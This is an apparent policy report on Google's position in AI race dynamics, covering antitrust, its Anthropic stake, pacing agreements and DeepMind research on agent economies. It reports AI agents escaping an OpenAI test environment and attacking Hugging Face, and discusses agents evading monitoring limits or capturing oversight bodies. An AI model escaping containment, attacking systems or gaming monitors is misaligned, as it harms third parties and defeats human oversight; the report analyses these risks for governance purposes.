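Google also controls an unusual number of the things AI companies need. It reaches users through Search, Chrome and Android, and it designs its own AI chips, called TPUs, which it rents to rivals. Jing (2026), in *Google Isn’t Competing in AI on a Level Field*, adds training data to the list. A publisher can block OpenAI's crawler without losing any search traffic, but it can't do the same with Google's. OpenAI and Anthropic therefore have to negotiate for, pay for or go without articles that Google takes for free, and Jing wants the rivals to sue.

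The size of this advantage is uncertain. According to internal Google reports cited by Jing, fully honouring publishers' wishes would have removed about 80 billion of the 160 billion tokens in Google's training data. But 80 billion is about 0.5% of the more than 15 trillion tokens Meta used to train its Llama 3 models in 2024. Free articles may help Google answer questions about the news more than they help it build the most capable model.

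Barry Lynn, who directs the American anti-monopoly group the Open Markets Institute, told Hendrix that both judges had shown "cowardice" over remedies and were surrounded by an "echo chamber" created by Google. A company that could shape the views of the officials meant to restrain it would pose a structural risk much like that of the tobacco companies Kulveit and colleagues describe. But the legal and practical reasons both judges gave are a more ordinary explanation for their refusal to order a sale.

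Lynn was more positive about the lawsuits themselves, which he thinks kept Google from making very disruptive takeovers. Google acquired a very large stake in Anthropic while the cases were under way, though it did not take over the company.

### Google's stake in Anthropic

Castro's *How DOJ’s Proposal to Break Up Google Would Hurt U.S. Competitiveness* says Google invested $2 billion in Anthropic in 2023. In April 2026, Google committed up to $40 billion more, with $10 billion paid at once and $30 billion to follow if Anthropic met performance targets, according to Reuters' *Google strengthens AI push with $40 billion investment in Anthropic*. Google also agreed to supply 5 gigawatts of computing power from 2027, according to The New York Times' *Google commits to invest up to $40 billion in Anthropic*.

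When Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026, Google bought about $10 billion of shares in a private sale at the same price. Zinner (2026) explains in *Anthropic After the IPO* that the purchase counted toward financing Google had already promised, and cut the amount Anthropic could still request from $20 billion to $10 billion.

Google now owns 13.4% of Anthropic, according to *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today's IPO* (Lichtenberg, 2026). The stake cost about $33 billion and was worth about $147 billion at the offer price. Fortune's *Amazon and Google have billions riding on Anthropic* (2026) describes earlier court documents that showed a stake of about 14% and a contractual limit of 15%.

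These shares give Google no general vote, so it can't choose any of Anthropic's seven directors. They become voting shares only when Google sells them to an unaffiliated buyer, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*. Anthropic's seven co-founders hold 50.1% of the general shareholder vote, which elects three directors. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial interest in the company, elects the other four.

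Google has more leverage through its contracts. Anthropic must spend at least $121.3 billion with Google between April 2026 and July 2033, whether or not it uses the computing power. Anthropic also earned about 44% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026 through the cloud marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. According to Lichtenberg, Anthropic warned investors that cloud companies might put their own computing needs first and learn things that would help them compete with it. Lina Khan, who opened an inquiry into such deals when she chaired the Federal Trade Commission, said the ownership stakes create "the deep kind of conflicts" that had worried regulators.

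Zinner points out that the contracts do not show that any supplier has used its leverage to pressure Anthropic. Anthropic also uses chips from Nvidia, AMD and Amazon, so Google could make Anthropic's work harder but probably could not stop it.

**Does shared ownership make the race less dangerous?** A company that owns part of a rival has less to lose if the rival wins, and the racing model gives a rough estimate of how much less. Suppose Google cares only about profit and starts with an enmity of 1, so a rival's safe success is worth nothing to it. Owning 13.4% of Anthropic makes Anthropic's success worth 0.134 to Google, which lowers Google's enmity to 0.866. Google then has less to gain by overtaking, so if Anthropic leads by 0.2, it can raise its safety level from 0.2 to about 0.23 (0.2 ÷ 0.866). This lowers the chance of disaster from 80% to 77%.

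If Google leads instead, Anthropic is as eager to overtake it as before, because Anthropic owns no part of Google. The softening is therefore small and affects only Google. Antitrust enforcers would also usually consider it a harm, since a company that profits from its rival's success has less reason to offer better products or lower prices.

Google's money and chips probably do more to speed up the race. They help a leading developer train larger models, and the contracts make slowing down expensive. The $121.3 billion comes to about $17 billion a year, while Anthropic's revenue for the first nine months of 2026 was about $33 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows Google’s $10 Billion Option and TPU Use* (2026). Still, Anthropic could afford to slow down for a while, since it held about $131 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June and expected to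 keep about $117 billion from the November share sales.

After the offering, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised that the company would take "as long as is necessary" to be confident that its systems were safe (Hindustan Times, *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*). Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's filing for the offering as evidence that the company will not pace frontier development unless the whole industry does. Either way, the founders and the board decide, and Google's shares give it no say.

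In a February 2025 filing, which Mintz quotes without naming the company, Anthropic told the court that a forced sale would lower Anthropic's market value and make it harder to "remain competitive in the tight race at the AI frontier". It added that weakening Anthropic would increase the power of its much larger rivals, which was the harm the government wanted to repair.

The objection was reasonable at the time, although Anthropic had an obvious interest in a high share price. A rushed sale could have pushed the price down just as Anthropic needed to raise money. It would not have taken back money Google had already paid, because another investor would have bought the shares. In March 2025 Anthropic raised $3.5 billion at a valuation of $61.5 billion, which made a 14% stake worth roughly $8.6 billion. A court-ordered sale would have put more than twice as much stock on the market as Anthropic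 itself was selling. The objection is much weaker now that Anthropic's shares trade publicly and investors have bought more than $80 billion of them in one offering.

Castro argued more broadly that limiting Google's investments would cut off an important source of money for American AI companies. He noted that Google's 2023 deal left Anthropic free to use other cloud providers. His argument is a good one about concentration, because a well-funded Anthropic gives customers an alternative to Google and OpenAI. The same facts are less reassuring about racing, because the money also keeps another strong competitor near the frontier.

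The Justice Department withdrew the demand because evidence gathered for the remedies hearing suggested a risk of "unintended consequences in the evolving AI space". According to Mintz, the department remained concerned that Google could use its capital to influence AI companies, so it asked for the advance notice of AI deals that Mehta refused. Notice would not have stopped any investment, but it suited this problem better than a forced sale. American merger law generally requires companies to report purchases of voting shares, so a company can buy billions of dollars of non-voting stock without telling the government first.

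A forced sale would have ended Google's claim on Anthropic's profits but left the cloud contracts in place, unless the court banned those too. The government's original plan might have done so, since Castro writes that it would have barred Google from partnering with companies that make "query-based" AI products. Such a ban would have reduced Google's leverage over a rival, but also taken away much of the rival's computing power. Google's opposition to this measure is therefore weak evidence that it worked against efforts to reduce structural risks.

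### Fierce competition and American leadership

Google's two main claims about AI correspond to the two variables in the racing formula. Its claim that competition is fierce implies a small lead, and its claim that America must not lose a race with China implies high enmity. With a lead of 0.05 and an enmity of 1, the leader's safety level is 0.05 and the chance of disaster is 95%. With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, the chance of disaster is 60%. If Google's claims are accurate, the industry is in the conditions where the model predicts the least safety.

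Combining the two claims in one calculation probably overstates the danger, because they concern different rivals. Google's closest competitors are American companies, and it may regard losing to OpenAI as a commercial setback rather than a national disaster. The model also assumes a winner-takes-all contest, but some of the competition Google described was over chatbots and phone assistants, where rivals can win customers with lower prices or more accurate answers.

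Google's claims also bear on how much harm a remedy could do. Data sharing could do little damage to Google's lead if that lead is tiny. If data sharing would "hamstring" Google, as Google told the public, then it must have a substantial advantage to lose, and competition is less fierce than it claimed. Google could consistently reply that the remedy would cost it money rather than a technical lead, but the harm to American AI would then depend on whether the American companies that received the data gained less than Google lost.

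It would be unfair in one respect to judge Google's lawyers by a theory of safety races, because American antitrust law leaves a defendant very little room to argue that competition is dangerous. In 1978, the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had forbidden its members to bid against each other on price. The society argued that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings, but the Court held that Congress had already decided in favour of competition. That case concerned an agreement among competitors, whereas Google was accused of monopoly, but a lawyer who told Judge Mehta that Google's dominance kept AI safe would have met the same difficulty, and would also have admitted that Google was dominant.

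It is fairer to judge Google by its own factual claims. In a 2025 paper, Google DeepMind put off addressing some risks on the assumption that researchers would see them coming and have time to respond. In the same month, Google said that competitors were close behind and that the country must not lose ground. A company in that position has strong reasons not to take the time to respond to those risks.

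## Has Google supported agreements among AI companies to slow down?

Google does not appear to have supported any agreement among AI companies to slow down in its own name. But in July 2026 Demis Hassabis, who co-founded Google DeepMind, proposed a standards body that could coordinate a slowdown among the leading developers. In September he praised an essay in which Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, asked the American government to waive antitrust law for some conversations between competitors. Google itself has said almost nothing about the pace of development, and the White House accord it signed that month does not limit how fast anyone develops AI.

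An AI developer that slows down alone may lose to its rivals, so several would have to slow down together to end a race. Antitrust law matters because such an agreement resembles a cartel. If competitors agree to improve their products more slowly, their customers get less than competition would have given them, which is the kind of harm antitrust law exists to prevent.

### What competitors may agree on

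Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law on agreements between companies, forbids those that unreasonably restrain trade. The law firm Holland & Knight explains in a guide to pacing agreements that courts decide what is unreasonable in one of two ways. They treat some agreements, such as price fixing, as illegal *per se*, so the companies cannot defend themselves by pointing to good results. They judge others under the *rule of reason*, weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. Courts also treat bare agreements to restrict output as illegal *per se*, and they might see a joint slowdown as one.

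The legal risk depends on what the companies agree to do. Suppose an AI agent escapes from a test environment at Google, and Google wants to work with OpenAI to prevent another escape.

Google could send OpenAI a technical description of the flaw, which is the safest form of cooperation. In 2014, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which both enforce antitrust law, published a joint statement on sharing information about cyberattacks. According to an article in Mondaq, a legal publication, the agencies thought well-designed sharing was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. They meant technical details such as threat signatures and defensive measures, not prices, costs or strategic plans. Google's engineers could therefore explain how the agent escaped, but they shouldn't mention when the next Gemini model will be ready.

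The two companies could also agree on a safety test that every new model must pass before release. Joint testing and common standards can be lawful, but courts would look at the details. A test that only the richest companies could afford might keep newcomers out of the market.

A test can also limit the speed of AI development. Holland & Knight describes a *capability checkpoint*, under which a developer whose model could break into software by itself at a certain success rate would need particular safety certificates before continuing. The checkpoint would amount to a pause if nobody could earn the certificates for a year, but only to a quality standard if developers could earn them in two weeks.

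Google and OpenAI could also promise each other not to start their next large training runs before June. This option carries the most legal risk because it directly limits what they produce, though either company could lawfully make the same decision alone. Mondaq advises companies that cooperate on safety to keep making decisions independently, and companies that agreed on pace would give up that independence.

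Holland & Knight thinks a safety argument is unlikely to save an agreement that a court considers a bare restriction of output. Even under the rule of reason, the companies would have to deal with a 1978 ruling against a society of engineers, in which the Supreme Court rejected the argument that competition itself was dangerous. They would need to show that slowing down helped competition, perhaps by making customers trust AI products more. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act protects some joint research and standard-setting, but Holland & Knight considers that protection only partial.

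Legislation avoids most of these problems. If Congress capped the size of every developer's training runs, the developers would be obeying a law rather than an agreement with each other. Companies can also lobby for such a law together, generally without breaking antitrust rules.

### Hassabis's standards body

Hassabis published his proposal in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* on 14 July 2026, when he was still chief executive of Google DeepMind. He wrote that "we are locked in an extremely intense, multilayered commercial and geopolitical race". He was confident that people could solve the technical risks of AI if they gave themselves enough time, but he thought they were not doing so.

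Hassabis wanted the United States to set up a body modelled on FINRA, a private organisation that regulates American stockbrokers under government supervision. AI companies would probably pay most of its costs. At first, developers of the most capable models would volunteer them for testing up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before it could be deployed in the American market. Hassabis added that the system could become stricter, "including coordinating a slowdown in development among the Frontier Labs if deemed necessary".

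In this proposal, Hassabis identified competitive pressure as a problem and supported an institution that could relieve it. But he mentioned the slowdown in only half a sentence, and didn't say who would decide that it was necessary, how long it might last, or what would happen to a company that ignored it.

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute complained that the body would evaluate whether models were dangerous "with no plan for what to do once they are" (quoted in Mowshowitz, *Demis Hassabis on the New Coming Age*). This is slightly overstated, because the final version of the plan would keep models that failed the tests out of the American market.

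The timing of the tests is a bigger weakness. In July, about 1,200 AI agents escaped from their test environment at OpenAI, and hundreds of them attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Holland & Knight, roughly 95% of the agents were running an unreleased internal research model. A review in the 30 days before release could easily have come too late to prevent the attack. It would also do little to slow the training of new models, where much of the race takes place.

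The rules could cover models from any country, but an American body could only keep a Chinese model out of the American market, not slow down training in China. Hassabis hoped that other countries would build on the American system and agree on common standards.

Hassabis did not discuss antitrust law, though his choice of FINRA as a model might help with it. FINRA writes rules for competing companies, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) oversees those rules. American courts have sometimes protected SEC-supervised rules from antitrust claims. If Congress gave similar powers to an AI standards body and a supervising agency, the body might be able to order a slowdown without any agreement between the companies. A body that the companies set up on their own would be much more exposed to antitrust claims.

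### The employees' letter

Two weeks later, on 28 July, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies, including Google, published a statement called Pacing the Frontier (2026). They wrote that AI companies might be close to automating AI research, and that each company and country was under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow that acceleration". They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for pacing AI development.

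The signatories did not ask for an immediate slowdown. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, Mowshowitz thought this was one reason so many people signed, since they could support preparing for a slowdown without agreeing that it was time for one.

Two of Google's competitors responded favourably as companies. Anthropic wrote on X that its own research pointed to the need for such tools. OpenAI wrote that AI progress might one day become so fast that "the world will need to pace the rate of AI advancement", according to CNA's *Tech employees call for US-backed global effort to manage risks*.

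Google's statement was far less specific. It told Bloomberg, "We are committed to developing AI safely and securely to benefit society," according to Metz and Ghaffary in *More than 1,100 workers of AI firms calls on US govt*. Google neither endorsed nor criticised the letter. The executives whom Metz and Ghaffary named as signatories worked for Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. Google employees also signed, but their signatures do not commit the company.

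Google's reticence is odd, because the signatories had asked for less than Hassabis had. They wanted tools that would make a slowdown possible, while he had proposed a body that could coordinate one. Google gave no reason in its statement, but its lawyers may have been cautious, or its leaders may have disagreed.

### Amodei's waiver and Hassabis's answer

On 12 September, Amodei published an essay called *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He argued that AI was starting to speed up AI research and that the attack on Hugging Face had shown how inadequate existing safeguards were. He proposed three steps:

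1. Each leading developer would give outside evaluators continuing access to its systems and staff, much as government supervisors work inside large banks.
2. Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of development.
3. Democracies would try to reach agreements with authoritarian governments, including China's.

Anthropic committed only to admitting evaluators. Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) objected that this would let others check what Anthropic was doing but would not slow the company down.

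Amodei acknowledged that agreeing on limits would be "legally challenging". He wrote that the government didn't need to join the companies' discussions but would need to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", according to CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*. A waiver for conversations about safety tests would change little, because the law already allows most of those conversations. The limits on pace that Amodei wanted would need a much broader waiver. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* also quotes him as writing that the "most effective method of pacing" was regulation covering every American frontier developer.

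Hassabis replied on X that "Dario's essay points towards the right path forward", in a post quoted in Hindustan Times' *After Musk and Altman, Google DeepMind founder backs Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*. He thought the details still needed work but "the direction is correct for meeting this critical moment". He added that this was also why "we recently put out our proposal" for a standards body.

Accounts differ on who joined Amodei's call. Holland & Knight and Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* mention only Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceXAI (also known as xAI). The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* lists Google DeepMind's head, Demis Hassabis, among those who endorsed the essay. Miller (2026), in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, writes that Altman, Musk and Hassabis endorsed "variations"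 of the proposal.

Miller's wording fits Hassabis's post best. Hassabis approved of the direction, but he did not mention a waiver or promise anything on Google's behalf. Altman promised that OpenAI would admit outside evaluators too.

It is harder to tell whether Hassabis was speaking for Google. By September he was chair of Google DeepMind and chief scientist of Alphabet, and the words "our proposal" suggest the standards body was not his idea alone. The DeepMind Institute, which publishes the laboratory's essays on AGI, lists his July essay among them. He had also spent months briefing the Trump administration, European officials and the heads of other laboratories, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). Some journalists took the essay as company policy. Infobae called it Google's proposal in *Google pide un marco regulatorio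 global para prevenir desastres* ("Google asks for a global regulatory framework to prevent disasters") (2026).

On the other hand, Axios describes the essay as a "personal manifesto". Hassabis published it on his own Substack page and signed it alone, and Google did not repeat the essay's ideas in its statement about the employees' letter two weeks later. Google DeepMind has clearly given the standards body some support, but there is no sign that Alphabet has formally asked a government to create it. Hassabis's praise for Amodei's essay is even weaker evidence of a company position, since it is one short post.

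### Is an exemption necessary?

Antitrust officials from the Trump and Biden administrations were sceptical. FTC chair Andrew Ferguson said that "regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging", according to Mondaq. Investors call anything that protects a company from competitors a moat. Established developers could gain one if Congress passed rules that newcomers couldn't afford to follow and also let the established developers cooperate.

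Stanley Woodward, who heads the Justice Department's Antitrust Division, suggested that existing law allowed some cooperation on safety. He said that anyone from a frontier laboratory who brought the department a concern "would get a meeting". Lina Khan, a former chair of the FTC, argued that existing laws could deal with dangerous products and that "there's no AI exemption from laws already on the books". Jonathan Kanter, who ran the Antitrust Division under President Biden, said that genuine cooperation on safety and security needed no exemption because antitrust law didn't forbid it.

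Kanter is probably right about warnings, joint testing and most common standards. But his answer doesn't help companies that want to agree on the pace of development, the most legally doubtful part of Amodei's proposal. Kanter also said that companies "do not need to coordinate" to make safe products. That may be true when the risk is a chatbot giving bad advice, but he overlooks the pressure on a careful developer when its rivals don't slow down.

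The best argument for an exemption is that the Justice Department's assurances do not bind anyone else. The department was reportedly considering new guidance, and a company can already ask it for a *business review*, in which it says whether it intends to challenge a particular plan. But as Mondaq points out, guidance only controls how an agency uses its own discretion. State governments and private plaintiffs can still sue, though judges may find the guidance persuasive.

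Private plaintiffs who win an antitrust case can usually collect three times their losses. If a slowdown cost each of 20 million subscribers $10, for example, the companies would owe $600 million instead of $200 million. Google could afford that, but it might worry more about years of litigation and having to hand over internal messages. Lawyers might advise their clients to avoid even conversations that are probably legal. Congress could remove that fear by passing a narrow exemption, but no agency could.

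Critics suspected a commercial motive. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) called the request for an exemption "a ruse". Il Foglio's *Creating an AI cartel under the guise of geopolitics* (2026) argued that Anthropic was trying to raise its rivals' costs by accepting a burden and then asking governments to impose it on everyone else. The American Conservative said a joint slowdown would let unprofitable companies spend less on training without fear that a rival would overtake them.

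The American Conservative also draws a comparison with railway cartels, whose members lobbied for laws requiring railways to publish their rates. Once the rates were public, no member could secretly offer a discount. Outside evaluators could similarly reveal whether an AI company was breaking an agreement to slow down. The comparison applies even if every company is sincere, because the same monitoring that would reassure a careful developer that its rivals had slowed down would also reassure a cartel member that nobody was cheating.

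Companies that feared a disaster would want much the same limits as companies that wanted higher profits, so the terms of a pacing agreement are better evidence of whether it is a cartel than the companies' self-interest. An agreement is harder to abuse if independent people set the limits, if it covers only the training of the most capable models, and if it leaves prices alone. Hassabis's plan has some of these features. Axios reports that independent members would hold most of the board's seats, and models from startups and universities would be exempt unless they reached the frontier. A challenger would still have to follow all the rules as soon as it caught up.

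As far as its published statements show, Google has neither requested nor rejected an exemption for a coordinated slowdown among AI companies. In October, Koenig (2026) reported in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* that AI companies had approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption. The report's opening refers only to "artificial intelligence companies", which doesn't establish that Google was one of them. OpenAI took a clearer position, with Altman saying that the company did not need to wait for an exemption or new legislation before starting work on safety, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*.

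Google also had its own reason to keep quiet. In its appeal against the search ruling, it was arguing that AI companies were competing successfully without help. If it had asked for permission to limit competition with those companies, the government could have quoted the request in court. Google's lawyers almost certainly saw this problem, though no public evidence shows that it influenced the company.

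### The subscribers' lawsuit

Six days after Amodei's essay appeared, four people who paid for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceXAI and Google. They filed the case on 18 September in the federal court for the Northern District of California, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI face lawsuit claiming AI slowdown harms subscribers* (2026). They claim that the companies illegally agreed to slow development, which would make paid subscriptions less valuable. They want to represent other subscribers nationwide.

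The plaintiffs say most of the coordination took place on 12 September, when Amodei published his essay and the other three leaders publicly agreed with him. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs trace its beginnings to the employees' letter in July. They argue that competitors may not "decide among themselves that competition is too dangerous", an argument that closely follows the Supreme Court's reasoning in the engineers' case.

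The plaintiffs do not object to a company slowing down by itself or to companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, warned that AI "could kill us all" if private agreements between companies controlled its safety. The plaintiffs want "individual accountability" instead of collective restraint. But individual restraint may achieve much less than a common rule, as it did in Gan's model. The plaintiffs' position still allows such a rule if a government makes it.

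The public evidence against Google looks weak. The plaintiffs have to prove that the companies agreed on something, not just that several executives held the same opinion. Hassabis wrote that the details still needed working through, which suggests that the companies had not settled any terms. The July letter is even weaker evidence, because its signatories were asking a government to act and Google did not endorse it. The companies' private messages might show more if a judge allows the case to continue.

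Google did not immediately respond to the Associated Press's request for comment on 19 September, and the first news reports of the case do not mention an answer in court. The case was then a proposed class action, meaning the judge had not yet decided whether the four plaintiffs could represent anyone else.

The lawsuit strengthens the argument for legal certainty even if it fails. The companies were sued within a week over just a few supportive posts, and Woodward could not have prevented that by promising that the Justice Department wouldn't sue.

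### What Google signed

On 29 September, Sundar Pichai signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on Google's behalf, so the accord is better evidence of the company's position than anything Hassabis wrote. It provides for controls and audits but includes no penalties and no limit on the pace of AI development.

The accord may weaken the race slightly. If all six signatories pay for audits, none gains an advantage by skipping them. However, without penalties, a company under pressure can quietly do less than it promised. The companies can also still train new models as fast as before, and in Gan's model extra safety spending did much less good without a limit on speed.

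In the accord, six competitors made a common promise about safety controls although Congress had passed no antitrust exemption, which fits Kanter's view that companies can already cooperate on safety. They made no promise about the pace of development, where antitrust law is a much greater obstacle. Politics may have been another obstacle, since earlier that month President Trump had dismissed the idea of AI destroying humanity as a "HOAX".

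Anthropic has since taken a much more specific position on pace than Google. At the end of November, Amodei published a second essay with five principles for legislation, including a speed limit on *recursive self-improvement*, the use of AI to build better AI. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a hostile commentary, quotes a post in which he also wrote that Anthropic had delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Six weeks is a short time, and the claim rests on Anthropic's own account, but it illustrates that a company can slow down by itself without a waiver.

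The promise to admit outside evaluators has been harder to keep. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz credits Anthropic and then OpenAI with making it, but writes that neither company is giving evaluators full employee-like access, partly to protect its intellectual property. Google does not appear to have made the same promise or announced a comparable delay.

This access matters because outsiders cannot easily see how fast a company is developing AI. Amodei compared his speed limit to the SALT treaties, which capped American and Soviet nuclear missiles. The New Indian Express replied that satellites could count missiles, but a data centre training a new model looks the same from outside as one answering users' questions. Google has not said publicly whether it would give inspectors the access they need.

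Hassabis's July essay meets the test for addressing race dynamics because he identified the race as a problem and supported a body that could slow it down. His September post repeated that support without adding a commitment. Google has said nothing in its own name about slowing down. Its reply to the employees' letter did not mention competition, and the accord it signed does not cover the pace of AI development. Google has not opposed slowing down either, so its silence does not amount to working against it.

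Google could end that silence without waiting for Congress by accepting Woodward's offer of a meeting and asking the Justice Department to review one specific proposal, such as a capability checkpoint run by independent testers. A favourable answer would not protect Google from private lawsuits, but the request would state a policy position in the company's own name.

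## What other research and policy positions from Google address structural risks?

Google DeepMind has continued to study structural risks since its 2025 safety paper set them aside. Its researchers have proposed registers, taxes and anti-monopoly rules for markets in which AI agents trade with each other. The company also acknowledges that some of its own precautions achieve little unless its rivals take them too. But Google has asked legislators for much less than its researchers recommend. Its clearest requests for new law concern job training and employment data, and the boldest calls for international bodies come from Demis Hassabis personally.

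### Markets of AI agents

AI agents may soon buy, sell and negotiate for people faster than anyone can supervise them. Five months after the safety paper appeared, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind warned in *Virtual Agent Economies* that a crisis among these agents could spread to the human economy. They cite as a precedent the "flash crash" of 2010, a sudden collapse in share prices that is usually thought to have been set off by automated trading programs. Those programs were much simpler than today's agents and traded only in financial markets.

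Agents could also widen inequality. Tomašev and colleagues cite preliminary studies in which more capable AI assistants negotiated better deals. If two people each sent an assistant to bargain for the same holiday flat, for example, the person with the more capable one could have an advantage. The gain on one flat is small, but assistants might bargain over almost everything their owners buy. On spending of $30,000 a year, terms that are 2% better are worth $600, which people who can't afford the better assistant would miss out on.

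Much depends on *permeability*, the researchers' term for how easily events among the agents affect the human economy and vice versa. They expect a highly permeable agent economy to emerge by accident. No single company could prevent this, because permeability results from everyone's choices together, and changing it means solving a "collective action problem". Every agent in a crash might also be doing exactly what its owner wanted, so the danger closely fits the definition of a structural risk.

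*Virtual Agent Economies* proposes several institutions. Agents might trade in their own currency, with controls on exchanging it for ordinary money, so that a crash among them would do less damage to the wider economy. Each agent would have a permanent digital identity and a set of signed certificates. For example, a marketplace could certify that a seller's agent had completed its past deals, and a buyer's agent could check the signature before paying. Regulators could revoke the certificates of agents that broke the rules, and legislators might ban transactions with unregistered agents.

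Certificates would help more against fraud than against a crash, since a crash can start among agents with perfect records. A separate currency would address contagion more directly. But Tomašev and colleagues concede that a completely sealed market would be useless, because agents are valuable only if they can affect the outside world.

### An AGI that nobody built

In December 2025, four of the same researchers and a colleague extended the argument in *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), suggesting that AGI might first appear as a "patchwork" of limited agents that can do together what none can do alone. In their example, one agent finds a company's filings, another extracts the figures, a third analyses the trends, and a coordinating agent writes the report. If enough such groups could handle enough kinds of work, the network as a whole might be generally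 intelligent.

No developer would have built this patchwork AGI, so developers' tests would not detect it, and people might not notice its arrival. Most methods for making AI safe assume one powerful system with one developer who can examine it before release. The patchwork might also include people whom the agents hire for narrow tasks, while the agents choose the goals.

Tomašev and colleagues propose four layers of defence: rules for the market, minimum safety standards for each agent, continuous monitoring, and outside regulation. They hope the layers will fail for different reasons, so that one layer catches what another misses. They also think a group of agents might be easier to govern than a single AGI, because regulators can observe transactions more easily than they can interpret a model's internal reasoning.

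One problem they discuss is a small version of the race between AI developers. Safety checks use computing power and slow an agent down. If these checks raise the cost of a task from 10 cents to 12, a buyer who can't tell a careful agent from a careless one will choose the cheaper one, and careful agents will lose business. The researchers suggest safety certificates that buyers would pay extra for. This works if buyers value the added safety at more than 2 cents, but they have no such reason to pay when the harm falls on someone else.

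Tomašev and colleagues suggest taxing agents for harm they cause to others. In their example, an agent fills a shared database with repetitive text, which makes everyone else's searches slower and less accurate. If the agent saves 5 cents by doing this but adds a hundredth of a cent to the cost of each of 10,000 later searches, the other users lose a dollar. A one-dollar fee would make the agent stop. They would calculate the fee automatically from how closely new text resembled existing entries, though they admit that repetition is sometimes useful.

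Their other measures include:

- **Circuit breakers** that slow or halt trading when activity rises abnormally. The exact triggers would stay secret, since agents might learn to operate just below a published limit.
- **Deposits** that an agent's owner forfeits if the agent acts maliciously or negligently.
- **Liability and insurance** for groups of agents, modelled on the way the law holds a company responsible for what its employees do together.
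- **Anti-monopoly measures**, including taxes on excessive accumulation of computing power, so that no agent, group of agents or company coordinating them becomes too powerful.

The last of these directly concerns concentration of power. Tomašev and colleagues warn that whoever has the best infrastructure for coordinating agents could gain disproportionate economic advantages. Google is an obvious candidate. It published Agent2Agent, a standard that lets agents from different companies work together. The researchers call such standards a "critical enabler" of a patchwork AGI. If standards made connecting agents almost effortless, the network could grow faster than the safeguards. But a common standard is also a sensible place to build in agent identities and activity records, so Google's work on one doesn't necessarily make the problem worse.

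The proposal has two gaps. The researchers recognise that a powerful group, or the patchwork AGI itself, might capture the central authority that runs the registers and enforces the rules. They call for arrangements to keep that authority accountable but don't design any. Owners might also keep their agents out of the controlled market if trading elsewhere were cheaper. A law or a platform too large to avoid could force them to join, but the platform would reduce one structural risk by increasing another.

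Coordination among agents is already a practical concern. In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. Testing any one of them alone could have missed what they did together. The agents were not a patchwork AGI, because they all belonged to one company and were in a test rather than a market.

In 2023, Google DeepMind researchers Lewis Ho and Allan Dafoe, with others, compared four possible international bodies for advanced AI, including one that would set standards and might monitor compliance. *Intelligent AI Delegation*, published in 2026 by Google DeepMind's Tomašev, Franklin and Simon Osindero, presents a framework for tracking authority and responsibility when agents pass work to one another.

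All this research addresses structural risks, often with more specific remedies than the 2025 safety paper offers for misalignment in markets of agents. But *Distributional AGI Safety* ends by appealing to safety researchers rather than legislators. Google lists *Virtual Agent Economies* among the work of its *AI & Economy Research Program*, and so promotes the research without adopting its proposals. Google does not appear to have asked a government to register agents, tax their transactions or limit their owners' power, or to have taken any other policy position on those measures.

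### Precautions that depend on rivals

The *Frontier Safety Framework* sets out how Google DeepMind tests its most capable models and responds when one becomes dangerous. It defines *critical capability levels*, such as the ability to give people with modest resources substantial help with a biological weapon. When a model reaches one of these levels, Google DeepMind decides what safeguards it needs and how strongly to protect its weights from theft.

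Google DeepMind (2025) called security a "collective-action problem" when it announced version 2.0 of the framework on 4 February 2025. It said that one developer's protections are worth much less to society if others don't adopt them.

A hypothetical example shows why Google can do little alone to reduce the overall risk of model theft. Suppose five developers have equally dangerous models, and each has a 20% chance of having its model stolen in a given year. If the thefts are independent, the chance that thieves obtain at least one model is 67%. If Google alone reduces its own risk to 1%, that chance falls only to 59%. If all five developers do the same, it falls to 5%. The example overstates the benefit of Google acting alone, because thieves who find its model well guarded can try harder elsewhere.

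Versions 3.0 (September 2025) and 3.1 (April 2026) of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* both keep this acknowledgement, stating that some precautions will effectively protect society "only if all relevant organizations provide similar levels of protection". Version 3.1 is even firmer about AI that could replace any of Google's teams working on AI capabilities. It recommends exceptionally strong security for such a model, even though this would hinder innovation, and states that the whole field must adopt it.

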